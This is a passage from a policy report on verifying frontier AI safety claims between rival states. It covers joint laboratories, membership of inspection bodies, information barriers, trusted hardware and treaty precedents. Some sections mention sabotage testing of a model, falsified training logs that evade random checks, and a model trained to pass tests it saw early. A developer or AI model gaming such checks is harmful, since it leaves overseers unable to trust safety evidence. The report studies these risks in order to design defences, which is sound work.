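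Other members might have trouble seeing the training logs too. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include opening the logs to another member, so that would presumably need only a simple majority. The United States would have that majority on its own and could refuse the other eight founders. Joint ownership would serve verification only if every member had a right to see the records and no majority could remove that right.

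### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" describe at least three kinds of institution: a centre for safety research, a new public laboratory, and a single project that would replace all other frontier development.

A safety research centre would study models built by others, and Chatham House says it would need privileged access to companies' most advanced models, their training data and other material about their design and operation. Without a law requiring companies to share this information, the centre would depend on their goodwill, as the British institute does now. Chatham House suggests that an international centre might be well placed to negotiate access, and that the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation could protect it from political pressure. But Chatham House also reports a worry that researchers might need to copy a model to study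 it properly, which would increase the risk of theft.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a public laboratory that would train its own models. The laboratory would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, most of it for data centres. Its founders would be states in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

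Full members of this laboratory would vote and have access to its most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive projects, such as basic research or products that run in the cloud. A company from a full member could still be refused access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government. Members that passed on technology without permission could lose their votes, their access or, in serious cases, their membership. Petropoulos and colleagues also want a board of independent experts to audit whether the laboratory follows its own safety rules. These provisions cover only the laboratory's own work and would not let members inspect developers elsewhere.

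Europe has since begun something similar on a much smaller scale. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that seven European countries have launched a non-profit research laboratory called EFAI, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, and the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes its work as "sovereign AI research". EFAI therefore has little reason to show its records to Americans or Chinese, and it has no claim to see theirs.

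The most ambitious proposals would merge all frontier development into one project. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would prohibit all other training above a set amount of computing power. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also argues for combining frontier efforts in a single, highly secure, safe and transparent project.

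### Owning a model and inspecting one

Supporters of joint ownership can argue that it removes the need for verification. States that trained a model together would not have to rely on a company's account of the training. They could decide at the start what to log, and staff from every member would be on site, so nobody would need a warrant or a treaty request to get access.

This is a good argument about the joint laboratory's own models, but a laboratory's owners do not automatically know what happens in it. Government delegates at CERN or ITER discuss programmes and budgets, and their job does not include reading experimental records. Staff at both organisations are not allowed to take instructions from any government, so an Indian engineer at ITER works for ITER, not India. An AI laboratory with the same sensible rule would need to appoint reviewers who could read the logs and report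 to all the members.

The owners also want their project to succeed, which can make them poor judges of its safety. Seven governments and blocs own ITER, but it has to obey French law on nuclear safety. In January 2022 France's nuclear regulator, an outside body with the power to stop work, refused to let ITER go ahead with assembling the reactor vessel, partly because it wanted better evidence about radiation shielding.

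Owners who have no role in running the laboratory learn even less. Some people propose that governments and investors around the world buy shares in existing AI companies, which would spread the profits without creating a new organisation. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain corporate records, mainly board papers and accounts. These records do not normally include reward settings or test transcripts.

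The larger problem is that members of a joint laboratory can still build models elsewhere. The United States learns nothing about China's other fusion experiments from being in ITER. If a joint AI project became far ahead of everyone else, a member might accept that its rivals had no reason to compete with the project. But a member that distrusted the others would want to check, because the first secret competitor could gain a great deal by keeping the benefits to itself.

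Plans for a single project therefore include verification. In MacAskill's draft treaty, members could train a model outside the project with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations only if the project approved it. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that they were not giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. This oversight would require inspectors to examine a private training run, which State B is asking for now. Countries outside the project would have to show that they had done no such training without permission, or lose their trade in AI.

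Future of Life Institute (2024) likewise proposes a joint facility for all frontier training and a separate international agency to monitor and verify computing. Countries could import large numbers of chips only if they had made a verifiable commitment to safe practices. Belfield also wants both an allied development partnership led by the United States and an inspection agency.

Joint ownership could still make the inspectors' job easier. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by American officials and scientists in 1946, considered the same problem for nuclear energy. It argued that inspectors would struggle to police nations that could all lawfully work with uranium and were forbidden only to make bombs. If an international authority owned all the dangerous activities, anyone else caught doing them would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions. The United States presented a modified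 version of the plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

In AI, a complete merger would similarly mean that inspectors had to check only whether a developer had trained a model, not how. They could do this by monitoring chips and power supplies, without reading anyone's reward settings. This advantage would apply only above the computing threshold, which members would have to keep lowering as training methods became more efficient. Below the threshold, developers could still train models privately and make claims that somebody would have to check.

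### The case against, and the replies

In 2026 some advocates of international AI rules argued that a CERN for AI was a distraction. They thought politicians were most likely to support a new laboratory that tried to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. They also argued that a research centre would have no power to change how companies behaved. Merging the leading developers might help, they said, especially if it came with a pause, but the chief executives would never agree to it, and even a company far behind the frontier would resist. They wanted governments first to agree on limits no developer could cross, and then to create a body like the IAEA to verify compliance.

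Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed needed years of research. The critics assume that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will much more than research, which is therefore only partly true of verification. A joint centre could do some of this research for less than €30 billion, and states that did not trust one another might accept its methods more readily than a national laboratory's.

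Inspectors need to understand how developers train frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. Chatham House points out that a public institution could offer researchers another career, but adds that they may not want to work somewhere without the most capable systems. A laboratory that trained large models itself could give future inspectors practical experience. They could also rehearse inspections on the laboratory's own logs, including deliberately falsified ones, before inspecting a company.

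Supporters can also argue that governments could have both a joint laboratory and an inspectorate, as in the Future of Life Institute's plan. That is possible in principle, but the two would compete for the same few experts and the same political attention. MacAskill responds to the objection that a merged project is unrealistic by arguing that political opinion could change suddenly if leaders came to believe that AGI was near, and that it would then help to have a good plan ready. This is a reason to work on the project's design, but it doesn't help a state that wants to check a safety claim this year.

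The critics seem right about access. The versions of a CERN for AI that governments might fund would not entitle anyone to see a private company's logs. The version that might grant this access would also require companies to give up much more.

### The model that State A's developer already has

Suppose State A and State B jointly fund a safety research centre. The centre asks the developer to lend it the disputed model, along with the training logs and evaluation records. If the developer agrees, the centre's researchers can repeat the sabotage tests and check whether training penalised the model's written reasoning. If it lends only the model, they can repeat the tests but can't check for the penalty. If it refuses, membership of the centre gives State B nothing more to rely on, unless State A's law compels companies to cooperate.

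A new public laboratory would give State B good access to the laboratory's own models, but no better access to those of State A's developer. The laboratory could train two small models, penalising the written reasoning of only one, and find out which signs distinguish them. State B could then ask the developer better questions, but would have no more right to the answers than before.

A merger would help State B the most, but how much depends on whether the disputed model was trained before or after it. If the joint project had trained the model, State B could read the logs as a part-owner, provided that the founding agreement gave members that right, and the sabotage tests would be partly its own. But the developer has already trained the model, so it would bring it into the project as background knowledge. Under rules like ITER's, the developer could then keep the reward settings secret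 from other members even while the project used them. State B should therefore insist, before it agrees to merge, that developers hand over complete records of any model they bring.

If State A joined the merger and its developer then secretly trained the model outside it, the training itself would break the rules. State B would need evidence that the training had taken place, and inspectors with a right to enter the data centre, but it would no longer need to prove anything about the written reasoning. If State A never joined, its developer could go on working as it does now, and State B would own a share in a different laboratory.

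## Which states are admitted, and how rivals protect secrets

An international body can legally reach developers in a non-member state only through their business in member states, such as models they sell or offices and computers they keep there. The choice of members therefore limits what inspectors can see, whatever access rights are drafted later. The founders could invite every state, restrict membership to a small group of like-minded ones, or leave the matter to the United States and China, the home states of most leading developers. But the two are rivals, and neither will readily let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

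### When a smaller membership helps

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out an influential theory of membership in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They assume that states design an organisation to solve a particular problem. If members are strongly tempted to cheat, states should restrict membership, because a club can deny its benefits to anyone who does not contribute. States should also restrict membership if they can't tell which applicants really want to cooperate, since a demanding entry test deters those who don't. But if states disagree about how to divide the gains, they should admit more members, because a larger group has more to trade.

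AI developers and their governments have strong reasons to cheat, but exclusion would punish them only if members had something to withhold. Members could refuse to sell chips to an excluded state, but it would still enjoy the main benefit of verification, a lower risk of catastrophe. Its developers would also keep training models that nobody inspected. The securities regulators' memorandum shows that entry tests can work, but an honest one would exclude both the United States and China today.

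State B's main problem is that it doesn't know what State A's developer did. Koremenos and colleagues predict that states facing uncertainty about behaviour will set up a central body to gather information, but they do not predict a smaller membership. Their theory therefore gives more support to creating an inspectorate than to restricting its membership.

In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Christina Davis argues that international organisations often admit states because they are political friends of existing members, and that vague entry rules make this easy. This is a reason to expect verification bodies to be exclusive too. A group of friendly states could begin work quickly and share a good deal with each other, as Britain and the United States did when they tested models together. But friendship is a poor criterion for a verification body, because its members would then spend most of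 their time checking developers they already trusted.

A small group can include rivals if it selects members by capability. Seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 to agree on conditions for their sales. Any one of them could have undercut the rest. The group now has 48 members. An AI body could likewise begin with the home states of frontier developers, including rivals, and admit others later under rules the founders had set. Later applicants may wait a long time, however. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and China has opposed India's application since 2016.

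### Everyone, or only two

Opening the body to all states would make it harder to dismiss as a tool of one bloc. States without frontier developers would get a say over risks that cross their borders, and the body could recruit inspectors from more countries. The leading states would object that most members could vote for strict inspections without having to host any. They would also worry about how many governments would receive the body's reports.

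An agreement between two rivals avoids those objections, and Argentina and Brazil provide an encouraging precedent. Both had run secret nuclear programmes. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, under which Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. They did not wait for a wider agreement, though the IAEA also inspects both countries. The precedent makes an agreement between the United States and China look easier than it would be, because Argentina and Brazil had recently returned to civilian rule and were already giving up their rivalry.

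A body with only two members has no third party to settle disputes between them. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no independent inspectorate. When Washington later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the treaty ended in 2019. An agreement between the United States and China would also give other governments no right to see the inspectors' findings, even about models their own citizens used every day.

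One compromise is to start with the two rivals, the United States and China, and let other states join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the two countries jointly lead a group of states that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. They want to stop anyone building superintelligence prematurely, which is much more ambitious than checking safety claims. But both goals call for including the two countries, because rules that did not bind them would leave out most of the developers that matter.

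### The September call and the Paris declaration

In September 2026 a group of governments asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators sufficient access. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. By 21 September, 21 national leaders and ministers from 20 countries had signed, including both Finland's president and prime minister, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries in the version the Dutch government released the next day.

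The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so it had support from several continents but almost none from the home states of leading developers. The wording is also cautious, since to "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing advice on how governments should do it themselves.

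A body of only these signatories would still have had some reach. The European Commission can already question any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. In 2025 OpenAI announced large data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and a treaty could oblige both governments to admit inspectors to computers on their territory. But a developer could train a disputed model, or store its logs, in a country outside the group.

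In November a second statement brought in some of the missing states and several companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed the first statement in September, while Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone were new. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed alongside smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. Google, Meta, the Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese governments are not on the list.

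Admitting American companies without their government does not get round the central condition, because the companies' promise is too weak. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already refuses to show anyone its training logs could sign this and keep refusing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The companies also could not promise to defy the US government, which had asked two of them only weeks earlier to keep new models from British testers.

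The declaration could still be useful groundwork for a stronger agreement. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to work towards common technical standards. If State A later joined a stronger agreement, inspectors would at least have an accepted way to describe a sabotage test.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has opposed new international bodies while opening talks with its main rival. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that this blocks bodies that could write rules and offers no alternative rules. Canada signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and safety. The G20 works by agreement and cannot compel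 anyone, so a member as powerful as the United States can usually keep an inspectorate out of the group's plans.

The US-China talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Before the talks began, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that they would be vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. It also mentions American accusations that China had stolen AI technology. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) reports that by early November the governments had held their first official AI dialogue and made it permanent.

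Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. So far, the two governments have announced only a channel for talks and warnings. The state sending a warning decides what it contains, so the channel would help State B only if State A already wanted to tell it something.

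Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that this mistrust need not prevent a stronger agreement, and that a workable pact would rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That seems right, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties without trusting each other. But somebody has to check whether a developer's unreleased model has shown a warning sign, which again raises the question of access to private models and evaluation records.

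China also wants a new organisation, though not necessarily an inspectorate. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised joint innovation, wider access to AI for developing countries and coordinated rules. These aims could attract many members, including some that feel left out of Western groups, but a state can share all of them without opening its laboratories to inspection. For State B, the number of members would matter less than whether the charter required China, or any other home state, to admit inspectors.

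Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split technical standards, and that new UN mechanisms could prove hollow. Such a split would weaken verification. If each bloc certified its own developers, State B would receive certificates from State A's allies, whose assurances it already has reason to doubt.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

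Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to bring the two sides together. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" to keep people in control of AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it would have four guardrails. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Of these, only the safety checks would require anything like an inspector, and much would depend on who chose the checkers and what they could read.

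The G20's membership suits this purpose better than the September group's because it includes every major power that declined to sign, but it also gives each of them a chance to weaken the text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a "coalition of the willing" that would have to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports British leadership but says Britain needs the United States and China to take part.

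If the great powers refused, a British-led coalition could do more than the September signatories alone. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain is one of its home states and could pass a law requiring its British staff to admit inspectors. The parent company is American, though, and could keep sensitive logs in America. A coalition could also train inspectors and test methods so that both were ready if the great powers changed their minds. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. The risk is that preparation becomes a substitute for access, and the coalition gains members and refines its inspection plans while still being unable to examine the models.

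### What a rival's inspectors could learn

Even a government with nothing to hide about safety would hesitate to admit State B's officials. They might copy the weights or the training methods, and they might also learn how to attack the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities during its tests of frontier models, and a list like that would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service. Visitors to a data centre can also learn about its locks, cameras and network.

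Companies are wary of each other even without a geopolitical rivalry. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, but the plan covered only public ones. State B, by contrast, is asking for an unreleased model and the records of how the developer made it.

These risks need different precautions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to use chips for verification, notes that a frontier model's weights can be terabytes in size, which may make unauthorised copying easier to spot. This is a real advantage over microbes or blueprints. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If the only cable leaving the test room carried 10,000 bits a second, which is plenty for written answers, a thief would need about 25 years to send one terabyte through it. But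 a slow cable would not protect the reward settings, and a useful training trick might be short enough for an inspector to write on a postcard or memorise.

### Tests on site and answers of one word

The simplest protection is to keep the model and its records on the developer's premises. Inspectors bring their questions, watch the tests and leave without any files. Brazil used a form of this at its uranium enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of negotiation, the inspectors settled for a view of the surrounding pipes and valves, and could still account for the uranium entering and leaving. Inspectors could similarly test an AI model without reading its weights. Training logs would be harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because the same lines often contain both the secret method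 and the evidence.

An agreed program that reads the logs and reports only its answer would avoid this problem. Britain and Norway built something similar for nuclear weapons. From 2007 they studied how a state without nuclear weapons could help confirm that another state was dismantling a warhead, even though the measurements would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. They jointly built an "information barrier", a detector that hid its measurements and showed only a green or red light, and tested it in exercises with a radioactive source in place of a warhead. This shows that two countries can design such a device together, although Britain and Norway are close allies.

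An AI version would have to define the question very carefully. If the question were "Did any scoring process receive the model's written reasoning?", the two sides would have to decide in advance whether to count cases where a developer scored a summary of the reasoning, or trained one model on the judgements of another that had read it. They would also need a third answer, "cannot tell", for logs that are incomplete or badly organised.

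A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but each one can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can identify one setting among about a million. An inspector who could keep asking whether a penalty was larger than a given number would soon know its size. The agreement should therefore specify which questions inspectors may ask and how many. This would also stop State B from using a dispute about one model to investigate the developer's wider research.

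State B also has secrets to protect. Its best sabotage tests may reveal what it knows about weaknesses in current models, and a developer that saw the tests early could train its model to pass them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes checking a narrow set of claims while withholding the weights, the data and the evaluation questions. The tests would stay sealed until they ran, and each side would receive only the result.

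### Machines that both sides trust

This works only if both states trust the computer. If State A supplies it, State B will suspect that it prints "no" whatever the logs contain, and if State B supplies it, State A will suspect that it copies the logs. Arms control specialists have proposed building several identical machines and choosing among them at random. One does the inspection, and the side that didn't build it takes another home to dismantle. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to tamper with most of the machines and hope that the other side's engineers missed it. They might well miss tampering in an advanced chip, which contains billions of tiny components, so the two sides may prefer older, simpler chips.

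Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, in which each side would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in its own data centres and both would jointly create a data centre that each had verified. A developer could send encrypted records there, where an approved program would examine them and release only the result. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that a serious effort could make verification of data centres possible within a few years. The two governments would still have to agree on where to put the shared centre, who would guard it and who could switch it off.

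A trusted data centre could also check whether logs are genuine by repeating parts of the training. Inspectors would take one saved version of the model, train it with the data and reward settings recorded in the log, and check whether the result matched the next saved version. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they would choose segments at random. If a developer had falsified 1% of the segments, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it had falsified only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 26%. A short phase of training that put pressure on the model's reasoning could therefore escape a large and expensive inspection. Exact repetition is also difficult, because small rounding differences between runs can build up.

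Cryptography could replace some of this trust in machines. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from the model whose fingerprint it had submitted, without showing the weights. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that such methods can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

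That is true of simple statements, but the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the calculation being proved. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had run correctly once, though the run itself normally takes a fraction of a second. A frontier training run repeats far larger calculations an enormous number of times. A proof also cannot supply records that the developer left out. It might prove that the declared logs contain no penalty on reasoning, even though an undeclared run contained one.

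| Precaution | What it protects best | Main weakness | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the developer's premises | Weights | Inspectors may remember what they see | In use by agreement |
| Agreed program with one-word answers | Reward settings and transcripts | Both sides must define the question and trust the computer | Ready for trials on simple questions |
| Jointly trusted hardware | All three kinds of evidence | Hidden flaws in chips; disputes over control | Needs development |
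| Digital fingerprints of logs | Records against later changes | A false record also has a fingerprint | Ready |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights and data | Very expensive for large calculations | Ready for small claims, not for whole training runs |
| Inspectors from third countries | Secrets from the main rival | Shortage of experts; doubtful neutrality | Available, in small numbers |

Verification will still require consent even if the tools improve. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may prevent verification before technical ones do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing an agreement properly at home.

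### The American and Chinese verification paper

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine what past cooperation between the two countries suggests about checking each other's AI commitments. The twelve researchers, from China and the West, argue that verification can make each country more confident that the other is keeping its word, and so widen the range of issues on which they are willing to cooperate.

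They start from the view that governments must turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. An inspector could check the claim that "no scoring process received the written reasoning of this model", because it specifies a model, a record and a fact. Leaders can agree at a summit that "AI must remain under human control", but that statement is too broad for an inspector to check.

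Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. In State A's case, oversight might mean inspectors who watch the tests and interview staff. A proof might link the tested model to the one the developer declared. Infrastructure might provide evidence of what the chips were used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI cannot do without it. Combining the approaches helps because each leaves a gap. Interviews can uncover an undeclared run that no proof would cover, and records of computing use can contradict an employee's rehearsed answers.

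Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. They recommend considering how the two countries could develop verification methods together, so that both trust the result. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already identified verification methods and shared protocols as suitable for joint research, since rivals could work on them with less risk of spreading harmful capabilities or sensitive information.

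Twelve researchers can agree much more easily than two governments can, and neither government has adopted their ideas. The paper is still evidence that specialists on both sides can describe the problem in the same terms. American and Soviet scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests long before their governments allowed monitors onto each other's territory.

### Inspectors from states without frontier laboratories

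Few states with leading AI developers signed the September call, which might make its signatories suitable sources of inspectors. An inspector from Norway or Kenya would have no leading domestic developer to protect. Neither State A nor State B would have to admit the other's officials, and a third country's finding might persuade governments that would dismiss one from either rival. These countries also have a strong interest in honest results, because they would suffer from an accident involving a model they had no control over.

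Countries behind the frontier may still have a use for a developer's secrets. A rival at the frontier may already know most of the developer's methods, while a country trying to catch up could save years by learning them. Canada and the United Arab Emirates, for example, both want stronger AI industries. An inspectorate in a small state may also be an easier target for American or Chinese spies than the developer itself, so excluding the rivals might not keep the secrets from them.

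Neutrality is hard to maintain, too. Most possible hosts rely on the United States for defence or chips, on China for trade, or on both. The Korean War armistice assigned four supposedly neutral states to check for new weapons, but each side nominated states friendly to it. The UN-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The teams often disagreed along those lines. In 1956 the UN Command, which accused the communist members of obstructing inspections in the North, suspended inspections in the South.

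The shortage of experts may be the most immediate obstacle. A neutral team could hire former employees of frontier developers, but State B would question their loyalties and shareholdings. Countries without laboratories could train inspectors on open models. These inspectors would learn a good deal about testing but less about the private systems that developers use to train their largest models.

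Neutral inspectors therefore seem most useful alongside the technical precautions. If an agreed program reads the logs, the inspectors need enough skill to confirm that it ran properly, but they don't need access that would reveal the developer's methods. Singapore could plausibly supply such inspectors. It signed the September call, belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, and in 2025 hosted a conference at which American and Chinese researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

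### State B's question under each membership

Suppose the body is open to everyone and State B has joined, but State A has not. If the developer sells the model in Europe, the body can ask the European Commission what it has learned. It can also inspect any computers the developer uses in a member state. But the disputed model is unreleased and the developer trained it at home, so State B would probably get no access to the model, the training logs or the evaluation records.

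If State A belongs to a group of friendly states that excludes State B, inspectors might see all three. The founders would have less fear of espionage and might allow a long visit. If the members chose to share their findings, State B would then receive a favourable report from countries that depend on State A. State B could reasonably treat the report as better evidence than the developer's own statement, but it would not be enough to settle a serious dispute.

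An agreement that includes both states could do better. State B would submit its two questions, and the developer would prepare the model and logs at its own offices. Inspectors from a third country would compare the logs with the fingerprints submitted during training. They would then choose one of several identical computers at random and run the agreed program on it to check whether any scoring process had received the model's reasoning. State B's sealed sabotage tests would run on the model the same day, with the safety filters off. A second program would compare the developer's unpublished results with those it had declared. State B would learn the answers but nothing about how the developer had trained its model to be useful.

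If the program returned "yes", State B would have caught a false claim. If it returned "no", State B could be fairly confident about the declared training run, but less confident that there had been no other runs. State B could reduce that doubt by asking for records of how the developer's chips had been used, but State A might refuse if the chips were also used for military work.

The same arrangement would let State A question State B's developers. That would make the arrangement easier to accept, but not equally attractive to both states. If State A's developers were well ahead, any leak would harm them more than it would harm their competitors, and State A could conclude that it was safer to stay outside.

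## Why states join and why they stay

Whether State A joins a verification body depends on what it expects to gain and lose, which a simple model can make explicit. A state joins if

G + T > pL + K

G is the assurance a state gains about its rivals' AI by joining, plus any benefits that members share, such as computing power. T is the penalty for staying out, such as losing a market. The drawbacks of joining depend on p, the chance that inspection leaks the state's secrets; L, the loss if that happens; and K, the burden of obeying the rules. The numbers below are invented, and all except p are in the same arbitrary unit. State C is a country with no frontier developers.

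| State and type of inspection | G | T | p | L | K | G + T | pL + K | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, light | 10 | 5 | 2% | 300 | 10 | 15 | 16 | No |
| State A, deep | 40 | 5 | 15% | 300 | 10 | 45 | 55 | No |
| State A, deep with better precautions | 40 | 5 | 5% | 300 | 10 | 45 | 25 | Yes |
| State C, deep | 8 | 6 | 15% | 10 | 1 | 14 | 2.5 | Yes |

Under light inspection, the inspectors only query models, so State A learns little about State B and narrowly decides to stay out. Under deep inspection, they also read training logs in both countries. State A learns much more, which raises G by 30. But State B's side is also more likely to learn State A's secrets, which raises the expected loss, pL, by 39, so State A is further from joining. Deeper inspection attracts a state only if it adds more to G than to pL. With these numbers, State A would accept deep inspection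 if p fell below about 12%. Precautions such as using agreed programs that return one-word answers therefore affect membership as well as security. State C joins easily because it has almost nothing to leak.

The model leaves out two things. First, G depends on who else joins, because most of State A's gain disappears if State B stays out. Second, a government and its developers may weigh the risks and benefits differently, because a leak would hurt the developer most, while the whole country benefits from assurance about rivals.

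### How earlier treaties changed the terms

Nuclear diplomacy began by increasing the benefits of joining. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civil nuclear technology through an international agency, and the NPT later promised its parties help with peaceful uses. Suppliers then added a penalty for refusing safeguards. A 1978 American law stopped nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule in 1992.

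Nuclear assistance sometimes helped weapons programs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI body that rewarded members with computing power would run the same risk, since a member could use it to train the kind of model that should concern inspectors. The suppliers also weakened their penalty in 2008, when they exempted India from the 1992 rule. Other governments could conclude that an important enough country would get the trade without accepting the full condition.

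The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on T. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. Before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, they must obtain a certificate of peaceful use from its government. These limits put pressure even on the United States, which had helped write them. American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it came into force. The trade limits alone were probably not decisive, because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, which made K low. The limits have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join.

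The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used both trade restrictions and funding to encourage states to join. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were obeying the limits were exempt, so a state could avoid the restrictions without joining. In 1990 members created a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. They had stayed out before the fund was created, which suggests that the money mattered, though the export ban was also approaching. Every UN member has now joined.

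Trade measures would be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can find a banned coolant in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an uninspected model was used to design the refrigerator.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

An audit firm's working papers contain the evidence for its opinion of a company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, must be able to inspect the auditors of any company listed in the United States, wherever those auditors are. For more than a decade, China would not let it inspect auditors there.

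Negotiation alone achieved little. FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013) reported an agreement that let the two sides exchange documents for investigations but did not allow cross-border inspections. A trial inspection of one mainland firm followed in 2016. According to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, the PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing sensitive information or state secrets.

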